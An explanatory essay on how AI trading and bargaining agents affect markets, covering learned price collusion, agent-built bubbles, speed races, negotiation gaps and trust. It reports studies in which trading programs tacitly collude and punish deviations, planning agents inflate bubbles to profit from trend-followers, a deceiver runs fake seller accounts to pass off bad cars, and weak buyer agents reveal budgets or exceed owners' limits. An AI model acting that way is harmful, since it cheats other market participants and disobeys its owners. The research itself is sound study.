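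When noise is low, the price reveals whether someone traded heavily. According to Dou and colleagues, the programs trade at random at first, and heavy trading gets high scores because it is profitable against a random rival. As they experiment less, both trade heavily, which lowers their profits and the scores for heavy trading. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that light trading earns more after the price has moved only moderately. Once both trade lightly after moderate price moves, the price keeps moving moderately and they keep trading lightly. After a large price move, however, heavy trading still has the highest score, so both programs switch to it. The switch works as a punishment, although neither program knows that it has a rival.

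To check this, the researchers added an unexpected order from the noise traders. When it was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5% or more, both programs traded heavily in the next round and somewhat heavily in the round after. An order from a noise trader can therefore trigger punishment even when neither program has done anything to provoke it. When the researchers removed the past price from the programs' memory, collusion disappeared.

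With little noise, two speculator programs obtained about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, which raised their profits by about 10%. These figures fit the example above, where perfect collusion raises profits by only an eighth, from $1,600 to $1,800. Calvano and colleagues had noted that traders usually have less power over prices than sellers of goods, but that a small effect on prices can be worth a lot of money in a financial market.

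When noise is high, the programs hold back because of biased learning, a case of the hot stove effect described earlier. A program that buys heavily when the noise traders are also buying loses money and rarely tries heavy buying again. A lucky result, by contrast, corrects itself, because the program repeats the trade until its score returns to a realistic level. Losses from bad luck are largest when a program trades heavily, so the programs abandon heavy trading. Dou and colleagues call this restraint "artificial stupidity" and the restraint that occurs when noise is low "artificial intelligence".

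Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. That is a fair point about the word's ordinary meaning, but less accurate prices hurt other investors whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues accept that biased learning may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires punishment.

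The difference affects how long the profits would last. When the researchers forced one program to trade more in a noisy market, it earned more and its rival did not react. A competitor with a better learning method could therefore buy 450 shares in every round and keep the extra profit. In their 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues said that collusion of this kind requires "equally naive algorithms". Collusion sustained by punishment is harder to defeat, because even a cleverer trader that deviates loses profit when its rivals respond.

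Firms might be equally naive if they all bought similar software. An earlier Knowledge at Wharton article on the research attributed the common bias to the shared models on which trading programs are built. The experiments do not show that shared foundation models cause such a bias, because the bias in the experiments comes from the Q-learning rule itself.

### Programs that build a bubble together

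The programs described so far react to the last round. In a follow-up, Dou, Goldstein and Ji used trading programs that could plan ahead by anticipating how a trade now would change prices later. The market also contained trend-followers.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. Two speculators buy together and push the price to $106. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, pushing the price to $110. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back to $104. A trend-follower who bought at $109 has lost $5 a share.

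Coordinating on this plan is harder than trading less, for two reasons given in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once the price has reached $110, each speculator wants to sell first. And if one of them fails to buy at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. When trend-following was strong, the programs still learned such plans without communicating. They used a more elaborate version of the punishment that follows a large price move. The market also included traders who bet against mispricing, but limits on what they could trade kept them from stopping the bubble.

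Goldstein's slides on the research, published by the ECB, describe the end of such a bubble as a "crash-like reversal". This would differ from the cascades described earlier, in which agents hurt one another by selling. Here the fall is part of a plan that makes money for the agents at the expense of people who followed the trend. How much this would matter in practice depends on how many investors follow trends and how much money others have to bet against a bubble.

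### Would real markets behave like this?

An obvious objection is that few markets would stay the same for as long as these programs need to learn. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which is eight months to 1,600 years at one trade a second, or six hours to 19 months at one trade a millisecond.

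Firms can train programs in a simulation first, but much of what a program learns about colluding applies only to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the gain from collusion dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, so training in advance shortens the learning period but doesn't eliminate it. The objection that learning takes too long is weak for language models, since the GPT-4 agents raised prices within a few hundred rounds.

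The simplified markets in these experiments are a more serious problem. Most have two or three competitors who never leave. When Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave at random, the gain from collusion fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable. Real markets also contain many kinds of programs. Dou and colleagues varied how quickly their programs learned and found that collusion persisted, but the speculators always used Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues suspected that programs of the same type coordinate more easily, but left the question open.

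In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein replies that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people. He argues that people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, while AI agents "do not know the difference" between a laboratory and a real market.

This is true of a Q-learning program. Its table contains prices and scores, and the same numbers lead to the same trade whether the money is real or not. But an experiment also has to resemble the real market, and Goldstein's argument doesn't address that. In his own experiments, collusion depended on the market. The programs colluded when noise was low or high but much less in between, and they colluded less when there were more competitors. He also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which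 algorithms, so nobody can check whether the programs in the experiments resemble those used in real markets.

A language model may not treat a simulated market as a real one. The sample instructions in *Agent Bazaar* refer to numbered timesteps and a product called "food", which hardly resemble a real shop's accounts. A model that has read many descriptions of economics experiments could recognise that it is in one and behave as sellers in such experiments usually do. *Agent Bazaar* didn't test whether more realistic records would change the prices. Researchers could test this by running the same model in the same market twice, once with numbered timesteps and once with invoices, dates and product names.

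## Who gains when some agents are faster or more capable than others?

In most of the experiments described so far, the competing agents were copies of one program, so none had a lasting advantage. In real markets, some agents will react faster and others will bargain better, and their owners will gain more. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness.

### Standards that can disagree

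Equal access requires that everyone can get the same tools and information on the same terms. Informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to when they trade, including how they might lose. Reward for value provided requires that a profit be payment for something useful to others, such as a good match between buyer and seller or information that makes prices more accurate.

Suppose an exchange gives five trading firms identical computers and cables of the same length. Public news makes a share more valuable, and all five try to buy from a market maker who hasn't yet raised her price. One firm's order arrives first by luck, and the firm makes $40. The firms had equal access, and everyone knew the rules. But the winner provided nothing of value, because the market maker was about to correct the price herself.

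If one firm spends heavily on an agent that reads company accounts better than anyone else's, and the agent discovers that a share is underpriced, the firm's profit is a reward for information that nobody else had. But rivals that can't afford such an agent didn't have equal access. Giving every firm the same equipment would satisfy those rivals, but someone could still win $40 by luck, and firms would have less reason to build a better agent.

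### A race over millionths of a second

Speed is the advantage researchers have measured best. Latency arbitrage means profiting from an out-of-date price by trading at it before the person who posted it can change it. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell 1,000 shares at $10.02. Index futures jump in Chicago, and every fast trader infers that the share is now worth about $10.06. The market maker sends a message to cancel her offer to sell, while five other traders send orders to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If one of the five is first, it buys 1,000 shares at $10.02 and can resell them at $10.06, gaining $40 at her expense. If all six are equally fast, her cancellation arrives first only one time in six. She normally earns about a cent a share from ordinary customers, so she has to trade 4,000 shares with them to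 recover the $40.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that continuous trading creates a race for speed. As long as an exchange handles orders one by one, somebody is always first, however fast everyone becomes. They compared two investments that follow the S&P 500, the E-mini future in Chicago and a fund in New York. The two prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute but were nearly unrelated over a millisecond, and each gap between them was an opportunity for arbitrage. As firms spent heavily on speed between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical gap lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, so firms had to be faster to catch one, but the profit from doing so hardly changed. One new cable between the two cities cost an estimated $300 million and saved three milliseconds per round trip. They propose replacing continuous trading with frequent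 auctions, for example ten a second.

Some algebra shows who pays for the race in their model. Let N be the number of equally fast traders, including one market maker. Let L be what she would lose in a day if the others caught every out-of-date offer, and R what she earns from ordinary customers. She loses the race (N − 1)/N of the time, so her profit is R − L(N − 1)/N. Each of the others wins one race in N and makes L/N. Since any fast trader can choose either business, the two profits end up equal:

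R − L(N − 1)/N = L/N, and therefore R = L

If prices jump 100 times a day and each jump puts $40 at stake, L, the total at stake each day, is $4,000. Customers pay that $4,000 through a wider gap between buying and selling prices, whether there are two fast traders or twenty. With twenty, each makes $200 a day before paying for its equipment. Firms keep joining until each firm's equipment costs as much as it can win, so the customers' money ends up being spent on cables and computers.

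### What the London data show

For years nobody could measure these races properly, because order book data usually omit failed attempts to trade. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes those attempts. Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain the data, which covered 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

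| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Part of FTSE 100 trading that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The top six also accounted for 87% of the losing attempts, so they were mostly racing one another. But they took money mainly from other traders, who more often had the out-of-date price. The six accepted about 80% of the shares on offer in races and had supplied only 42% of them. Luck also played a part, because about 4% of the time the loser's message had reached the exchange first and small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

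The races cost other traders about 0.005% of what they trade. On a £10,000 trade, that is roughly 50p of the £3 or so that traders lose to the gap between buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the cost of this gap would be 17% lower without the races. They also estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The worldwide figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange.

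An ordinary saver would never notice 50p, and Aquilina and colleagues say that households needn't worry about it when they plan their savings. A market maker knows about her losses because the exchange tells her when her cancellation came too late, and she can pass the cost on to customers, who get no such message. The profits look hardest to defend when judged by the value provided, because someone who keeps a share for months gains nothing from a price that becomes correct ten millionths of a second sooner.

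### Did fast traders also make trading cheaper?

Defenders of fast trading reply that it has brought investors better prices. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied what happened when the New York Stock Exchange began publishing each stock's best prices automatically in early 2003. Specialists had previously published them by hand. The exchange made the change a few stocks at a time, which let the researchers separate the effect of automation from whatever else was happening in the market. Algorithmic trading increased, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, particularly for large companies.

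Brogaard and Garriott (2019) tested the prediction that the number of fast traders does not affect this gap in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*. They followed 279 shares on Alpha, a Canadian exchange that opened in November 2008 without any high-frequency traders and attracted 11 over the next four years. Prices on Alpha were at first worse than on the larger Toronto exchange, and came close to Toronto's only once a share had about four fast traders. New fast traders who mostly posted their own offers reduced other traders' costs, while those who mostly accepted others' offers, as the winners of races do, caused no harm that the researchers could identify.

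These findings are evidence against the simple model, but they are consistent with the London measurements. Automated market makers can be much cheaper than human ones and still charge more than they would without the races. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading lowered costs, and say most of the improvement came in its early years. Alpha was also a new exchange with unusually wide gaps, so a fourth fast trader may have helped more there than a twentieth would in London.

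The evidence on access is mixed too. Brogaard and Garriott note that membership of the New York exchange once cost millions of dollars, whereas a firm could now rent a cabinet beside the exchange's computers for an initial $5,000 and a monthly fee. By that comparison, access has become more equal. However, renting a cabinet doesn't give a firm the use of a $300 million cable. They also cite other research in which fast traders' profits stayed high because differences in speed limited competition.

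The language-model agents that small investors use would lose all of these races, because even a one-second delay is at least 100,000 times the usual winning margin. An agent that leaves an offer in the order book while it reads the news is like a slow market maker, whom faster traders catch every time. In the algebra above, a slow market maker earns R − L, which is zero. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that adaptive agents may still learn to race for speed because the rules of trading reward it, but they haven't tested this.

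### The first offer usually wins

A seller can also gain by responding quickly when the buyer is a shopping agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. The agents could ask businesses' agents about prices and services, then accept an offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage was below that range, at 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

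Accepting the first offer saves time and does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But suppose a customer would be equally happy with a meal from either of two restaurants, and the first to answer charges $23 while the slower one would have charged $17. An agent that doesn't wait makes its customer pay $6 more. The slower restaurant loses the sale despite its lower price, and it would gain more from buying faster software than from improving its food.

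Giving the agents more choice made the problem worse. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may then arrive first. They didn't test that explanation separately, and newer models may wait for more offers before accepting one. The customers were simulated, so the experiment couldn't show whether real customers would notice the loss. They probably wouldn't, because they never see the offers that arrive after their agent has accepted the first.

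### A strong negotiator against a weak one

Capability matters most directly when two agents haggle over a price, since every dollar one side gains comes from the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents knew the list price. The buyer's agent also knew its owner's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of what the product had cost the seller. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds.

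To measure the cost of a weaker agent, the researchers used DeepSeek's R1 as the strong model and compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from list price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

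The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive items dominate the last column. The discounts give a better idea of an everyday purchase. At these rates, a product listed at $1,000 sells for $939 when both agents are strong, $970 when only the buyer uses GPT-3.5, and $827 when only the seller uses it.

A weak agent therefore costs a seller much more than a buyer, probably because the list price limits the buyer's loss. A buyer whose agent gets no discount still pays only the $1,000 list price, whereas a seller's agent can be talked down to the product's cost or below. Zhu and colleagues report that weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average, but this is the drop in selling price, and profit falls much further. If the product cost the seller $800, replacing R1 with GPT-3.5 as the seller's agent would reduce the profit from $139 to about $27.

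Some weak agents acting for buyers paid more than the list price. The seller's agent asked about the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions advising against it, and the seller's agent then asked for a price close to the budget. Weak agents also broke their owners' limits more often. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded the buyer's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

Choosing the largest model doesn't guarantee an owner better results. Larger models bargained better within the Qwen family, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested models under a variety of market conditions, found no consistently strong link between model size and performance. Driving a hard bargain isn't always profitable either. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but lost so many sales that GPT-4.1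 earned more in total.

### Did people with weaker agents notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in a market for people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents posted listings and haggled in the office's chat system without consulting them again. The market ran in four parallel versions. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants didn't know about the different models.

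For a given item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner about 12% of that price when buying and 13% when selling. In one case, the same broken folding bicycle sold between the same two people for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The price gap may be somewhat overstated, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have picked better opportunities.

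The participants rated how fair each deal was, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got for them and 11 preferred what Haiku got. They chose after seeing the results of all four versions, whereas an owner in an ordinary market would see only one.

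Anthropic calls the inequality imperceptible to the participants, which slightly overstates the evidence. By the usual statistical test, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to rule out chance, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The stakes were also low, because only the deals from one all-Opus version went ahead and nobody actually sold a bicycle for $38. Still, the result makes it doubtful that people will complain when a weak agent costs them money. It also makes informed consent harder to claim, since someone who doesn't know that a better agent would have got $65 can't really agree to accept $38.

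Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Buyers who did it paid no less. If this holds elsewhere, people can't make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. However, Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform.

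### Will agents help people who bargain badly?

Many people bargain badly because they dislike haggling, lack the time or don't know what to ask. A cheap agent could bargain for them. In Project Deal, people who asked their agents to be friendly apparently lost little by it, so agents may reduce the advantage that pushy people have now. An agent can also ask a dozen businesses for details that a person would have to get by phone. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when the search returned the three best matches. Even a weak agent can be better than none. A buyer who would otherwise have paid the $1,000 list price saves $30 by using GPT-3.5, although the seller has the stronger model.

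This forecast assumes that an adequate agent costs less than it saves, that sellers will deal with it, and that list prices stay the same. But sellers who expect every customer to use an agent could raise list prices to leave room for the discount, and people without agents would then pay more than they do now.

A more pessimistic forecast is that people who pay for stronger models will get better deals. Zhu and colleagues worry that shoppers using small models on their own devices will have to bargain with large models that merchants rent in the cloud. Tomašev and colleagues imagine "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain for their users so often that small differences in skill add up to a widening digital divide. Both concerns depend on the strongest models remaining too expensive for most people, or closed to them, and on extra capability continuing to produce better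 prices. If bargaining skill levels off once a model is good enough, cheap models will catch up.

Equal prices for agents wouldn't guarantee equal gains. Suppose a stronger agent costs everyone an extra $20 a month and gets prices 2% lower. It pays for itself only if its owner spends more than $1,000 a month on things with negotiable prices. A household that spends $300 would save $6 and end up $14 worse off after the fee, while a retailer that buys $1 million of stock a month would save $20,000. A fee proportional to the price of each purchase would remove most of this difference, so the way companies charge for agents may matter as much as the amount.

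If buyers and sellers all upgrade their agents, haggling could become an arms race like the one over faster trading cables. The price may end up where it started, with both sides paying more for their agents and only the companies that supply the models better off. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus also arranged sales that Haiku missed, and an extra sale can benefit both buyer and seller.

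Both forecasts can come true. On the $1,000 product, someone who never haggles might save $30 with a weak agent while a neighbour with a strong one saves $61, leaving the first person better off than before but behind the neighbour. None of these three experiments included people who bargained for themselves in the same market, so nobody yet knows how much a cheap agent would improve on the deals people get now.

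## What makes people stop trusting a market in which agents trade?

In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, so an unequal division of gains doesn't necessarily drive people away. People are more likely to leave when they expect to be cheated and can't tell which traders would cheat them. Honest traders then lose business along with the dishonest ones.

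### How good sellers leave

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how a market can disappear even though buyers and sellers would both gain from trading. His example was used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one), but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and buyers pay only what an average car is worth to them.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, spread evenly, and each car is worth half as much again to a buyer. If every car is for sale, the average one is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer. But at a price of $15,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them, which lowers the average:

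| Price | Cars still for sale | Average worth to owners | Most a buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 75% | $7,500 | $11,250 |
| $11,250 | 56% | $5,625 | $8,438 |
| $8,438 | 42% | $4,219 | $6,328 |
| $6,328 | 32% | $3,164 | $4,746 |

These are Akerlof's assumptions converted into dollars. At any price p, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them, so the average car offered is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Since 3p/4 is always less than p, buyers refuse every price and no cars are sold. Each car would have been worth more to a buyer than to its owner, by an average of $5,000, and that gain is lost.

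The market survives if the worst cars aren't too bad. If the worst cars are worth $4,000 instead of nothing, the price settles at $12,000 and half the cars sell. If the worst cars are worth $10,000, buyers will pay $22,500 for an average car, and every owner sells.

Fraud hurts honest sellers as well as the buyers who are cheated. Suppose 99 sellers offer cars worth $10,000 each to buyers, and one cheat offers a worthless car that looks the same. Buyers who know the odds will pay $9,900 for any of the cars. The cheat collects $9,900, and the honest sellers lose $100 each, or $9,900 in total. Buyers break even on average, so the honest sellers pay for the fraud. If an honest seller won't accept less than $9,950, the sale doesn't happen. Akerlof counted such lost sales as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what the victims lose.

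### One deceiver with nine accounts

Language-model agents make this kind of cheating easier, because one owner can run many seller accounts that look independent, called Sybil identities, and have each describe its goods in a different style. Karten and colleagues tested the effect of Sybil identities in a second *Agent Bazaar* market, the Lemon Market, where twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers for 50 rounds. Language models run both sides.

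A car in poor condition is worth $5,000 to a buyer, and one in mint condition is worth $50,000. In each round, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings and may buy one car. Each listing shows a description, the price and the seller's reputation. Buyers discover a car's true quality after they buy it and can then vote on the seller. A seller's reputation is the share of favourable votes among the last ten.

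One deceiver runs three, six or nine of the twelve seller accounts and uses them to sell poor cars as better ones. The deceiver abandons an account when its reputation falls below 0.3, so an account can stay in use after seven bad votes out of ten. The deceiver then opens a new account, which starts with a reputation of 0.8.

With three fake accounts, the deceiver took less than 5% of all revenue, whichever of three models ran the buyers. With nine fake accounts, the deceiver took 10% to 17%. Bids fell from about ten per round to six.

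Fake accounts made up three quarters of the sellers but took at most about a sixth of the revenue, so buyers evidently avoided many of them. But even this much fraud can wipe out the benefit of trading. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a car gains $5,000 if it is in mint condition and loses $40,000 if it is in poor condition, so one fake in nine purchases cancels the gains from the other eight.

Part of the drop in bids probably reflects a shortage of cars from honest sellers rather than distrust. Raising the number of fake accounts from three to nine leaves three honest sellers instead of nine. If every seller lists one car, a buyer who sees five listings will always see at least two from honest sellers when there are three fake accounts, but has a 16% chance of seeing none when there are nine. The researchers also fixed the number of honest sellers in advance, so the experiment couldn't show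 whether low prices would have driven them out, as Akerlof's argument predicts.

Sellers' reputation scores were useful, but the ordinary buyers didn't use them consistently. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, while the fake accounts' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could have avoided many bad cars by refusing to buy from anyone with a score below 0.7, though this wouldn't have protected them from newly opened accounts.

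Karten and colleagues then gave buyers more sceptical instructions, which listed the normal price range for each level of quality, warned that some sellers lie, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. In the test with six fake accounts and buyers run by Gemini, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by about 30%. Buyers placed about as many bids as before but chose better, and went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even, though people who only break even have little reason to take part.

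The researchers also trained Qwen 3.5 9B as a buyer. It detected 92% of fake accounts, up from 88% before training. Its rate of buying was 11% from fake accounts and only 17% to 33% from honest sellers. The limit of one car per round partly explains the low rate for honest sellers, but the trained buyer probably also rejected good cars.

### Cautious agents and distrustful people

A buyer agent in the Lemon Market that declines to buy a car comes back in the next round. A distrustful person might leave the market, warn friends or put their money in a bank, but the agent can't do any of these.

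Agents may also keep trading when people would stop. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared language models with people in nearly the same experiment, in which customers rely on sellers who know more than they do. About 50% to 60% of human sellers took part, while participation among agents was generally higher, often close to 100%. The agents also concentrated their business on fewer sellers. Some customers' agents kept returning even though they earned less on average than they would have by staying out.

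This makes simulated markets a poor guide to how quickly people would leave. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on another comparison, which used 19 experimental markets with 342 human participants. An agent that keeps buying at a loss is also a practical problem for its owner, who would have stopped after a few bad purchases but may not see the ones the agent makes.

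### How much suspicion keeps people out?

*Trusting the Stock Market* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2008) treats distrust as an investor's estimate of the chance of being cheated. In the paper's simplest model, an investor who is cheated loses the whole investment. American shares had returned about 12% a year since the Second World War, and government bonds about 5%. An investor who puts the chance of being cheated at p therefore expects a dollar of shares to be worth $1.12 × (1 − p) after a year, and a dollar of bonds $1.05. These are equal when p is 6.25%, so anyone who thinks cheating is more likely than that should stay out of shares.

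Less suspicion is enough to keep people from investing if they must also spend a fixed amount of time or money to start, for example to learn about shares. If they then see a 2% chance of being cheated, they need five times as much wealth for investing to be worthwhile, so distrust should exclude small investors first.

The threshold is much higher for small-scale cheating. If a cheat takes only a tenth of the investment, p must exceed 62.5% for bonds to be better. The speed races described earlier cost other traders about 0.005% of what they trade, so even a saver certain to pay that would do better to invest. Anyone who leaves because of the races must object to them on principle or take them as a sign of something worse.

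In 2003, Guiso and colleagues asked 1,943 Dutch households whether most people can be trusted. People who said yes were more likely to own shares, by an amount equal to half the average ownership rate. They also put 3.4 percentage points more of their wealth into shares. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for optimism and attitudes to risk. Among customers of a large Italian bank, those who trusted the bank also invested more.

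A survey like this can't prove that trust causes people to invest, since some unmeasured trait could cause both. But the survey helps explain why many rich people own no shares even though they could easily afford the fixed costs of investing. Distrust of other people was almost as common in the richest quarter of households (62%) as in the poorest (66%).

### Withdrawals after the Madoff fraud

Better evidence of cause comes from a sudden loss of trust. In December 2008, it emerged that the American investment manager Bernard Madoff had been running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2016) used court records to find where his victims lived, then compared investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients didn't. It left out firms that had allegedly invested with Madoff.

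They estimate that the loss of trust led clients to withdraw about $363 billion from advisers, 21 times the $17 billion in court-ordered restitution. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of the withdrawals, so most of the money must have belonged to people Madoff hadn't robbed. At least 27% of it went into bank deposits. Advisers with clients in the affected areas were over 40% more likely to close.

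The financial crisis was at its height, so people had other reasons to move their money. The researchers controlled for local house prices and compared areas with similar wealth, age and religion. The increase in bank deposits also faded within about ten miles, and withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations. Madoff had drawn many of his clients from the Jewish community. News passing between acquaintances could produce that pattern, whereas a national crisis probably would not.

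Advisers who resembled Madoff's firm lost the most. Those who also helped clients with financial planning lost less, which suggests that personal contact protected them. An agent marketplace might offer little such contact, and distrust after a scandal there could spread among users of the same agent wherever they live. But because Madoff stole from his clients, his case is a better guide to how people would react to deceptive agents, like those in the Lemon Market, than to agents that merely trade faster or bargain better.

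### Did the flash crash drive investors away?

The flash crash of May 2010 is a closer precedent for harm without theft. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech that September, Schapiro (2010) said that every week since the crash, investors had taken more money out of share funds than they had put in. Brokers had told the SEC that small investors were pulling back. Some had a direct grievance, since the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of their stop-loss orders. Schapiro acknowledged that people might be leaving for various reasons.

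Investors at first withdrew only a small share of their money. They took $16 billion out of share funds in May, or 0.3% of the funds' assets, according to PLANADVISER's *May Net Fund Outflow Slowed* (2010). The average investor in these funds had lost 8% that month, and Europe's debts were in the news. InvestmentNews's *Flash crash aftermath?* (2010) reported that the research firm that produced the figures took them as a sign of investors' loyalty.

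The trend was also older than the crash. In *July 2010 Data Show Continued Trend Toward Bond Funds*, Reid (2010), then chief economist of the fund industry's trade association, dated the weaker demand for American share funds to 2005. He suggested that an ageing population and two recent bear markets were among the causes. Investors were also buying exchange-traded funds, which offset part of the withdrawals. Reid's employer had an interest in a reassuring explanation, but a trend that began in 2005 can't have been caused by the 2010 crash. The crash may have strengthened the trend, but weekly totals can't show by how much.

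In a poll of 1,035 American investors that August and September, 61% said recent volatility had made them less confident about trading individual shares, and 55% said the market was fair only to some investors (Associated Press, 2010). Nearly 90% of those with less than $50,000 invested thought it was unfair to small investors. The investors polled mostly blamed the price swings on the economy and company news, whereas financial advisers had mostly blamed computers. The poll covered only people who still owned shares, bonds or funds, so it missed anyone who had sold everything, but it does show that many people stay in a market they consider unfair.

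Professional investors had doubts too. Fortune's *pros lose confidence in the market* (2012) describes a survey in which only 2% completely trusted the market, though complete trust is a high standard for professionals. After Knight Capital's faulty software disrupted trading in August 2012, the fund company Vanguard denied that investors were becoming more averse to risk, according to Markets Media's *What Erosion of Confidence?*. Vanguard had a motive to deny it because it sells funds, but the withdrawals of May 2010 don't contradict Vanguard's claim.

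### What happens when people expect algorithms

People might also trade differently simply because they know algorithms are present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, tested this without letting an algorithm affect the result. Groups of six men traded an asset that paid random dividends for 15 rounds. The asset was worth 360 units at the start and lost 24 units of value after each round. In such experiments, people usually bid the price far above the asset's value before it crashes.

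Farjam and Kirchkamp compared groups who knew that all the traders were human with groups who had been told that an algorithm might be trading. No algorithm traded in any of these groups. Prices stayed closer to the asset's value in the groups that thought an algorithm might be trading, and people in those groups did not clearly trade more slowly. The researchers suggest that people may expect algorithms to be more rational, or may find trading against them less exciting.

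How trading agents affect people's trust in a market isn't well established. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, found that announcing that robots might be present didn't change how accurate prices were. Robots that did trade brought the prices of related assets into line but reduced what the human traders earned. People could therefore have a good reason to leave a market even if its prices were more accurate and nobody had cheated them.

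Neither experiment is a strong test of trust. Participants had already come to a laboratory and received money to trade with, so they didn't have to decide whether to risk their savings. The algorithms they imagined were also much simpler than agents that can write a misleading advertisement.

Willingness to use an agent is different from trust in a market where agents trade. Few Robinhood customers had an agent account in September 2026, but the rest may have been uninterested, unaware of the feature or waiting to see how it worked. Someone can also trust their own agent and still distrust a market full of other people's agents.

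### Losses, unfairness or not knowing who is trading

Losing money seems neither necessary nor sufficient to make people leave a market. Most of the money withdrawn after the Madoff fraud belonged to people he hadn't robbed, while few fund investors left in May 2010 after losing 8%. Investors know they are risking an ordinary fall in prices, but theft suggests that they misjudged the people they were dealing with.

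Perceived unfairness alone also seems too weak to drive people away, since many investors in the 2010 poll called the market unfair and stayed. They may have had no better place for their savings. Shoppers can leave an agent marketplace more easily by buying from a familiar shop, so perceived unfairness might matter more there.

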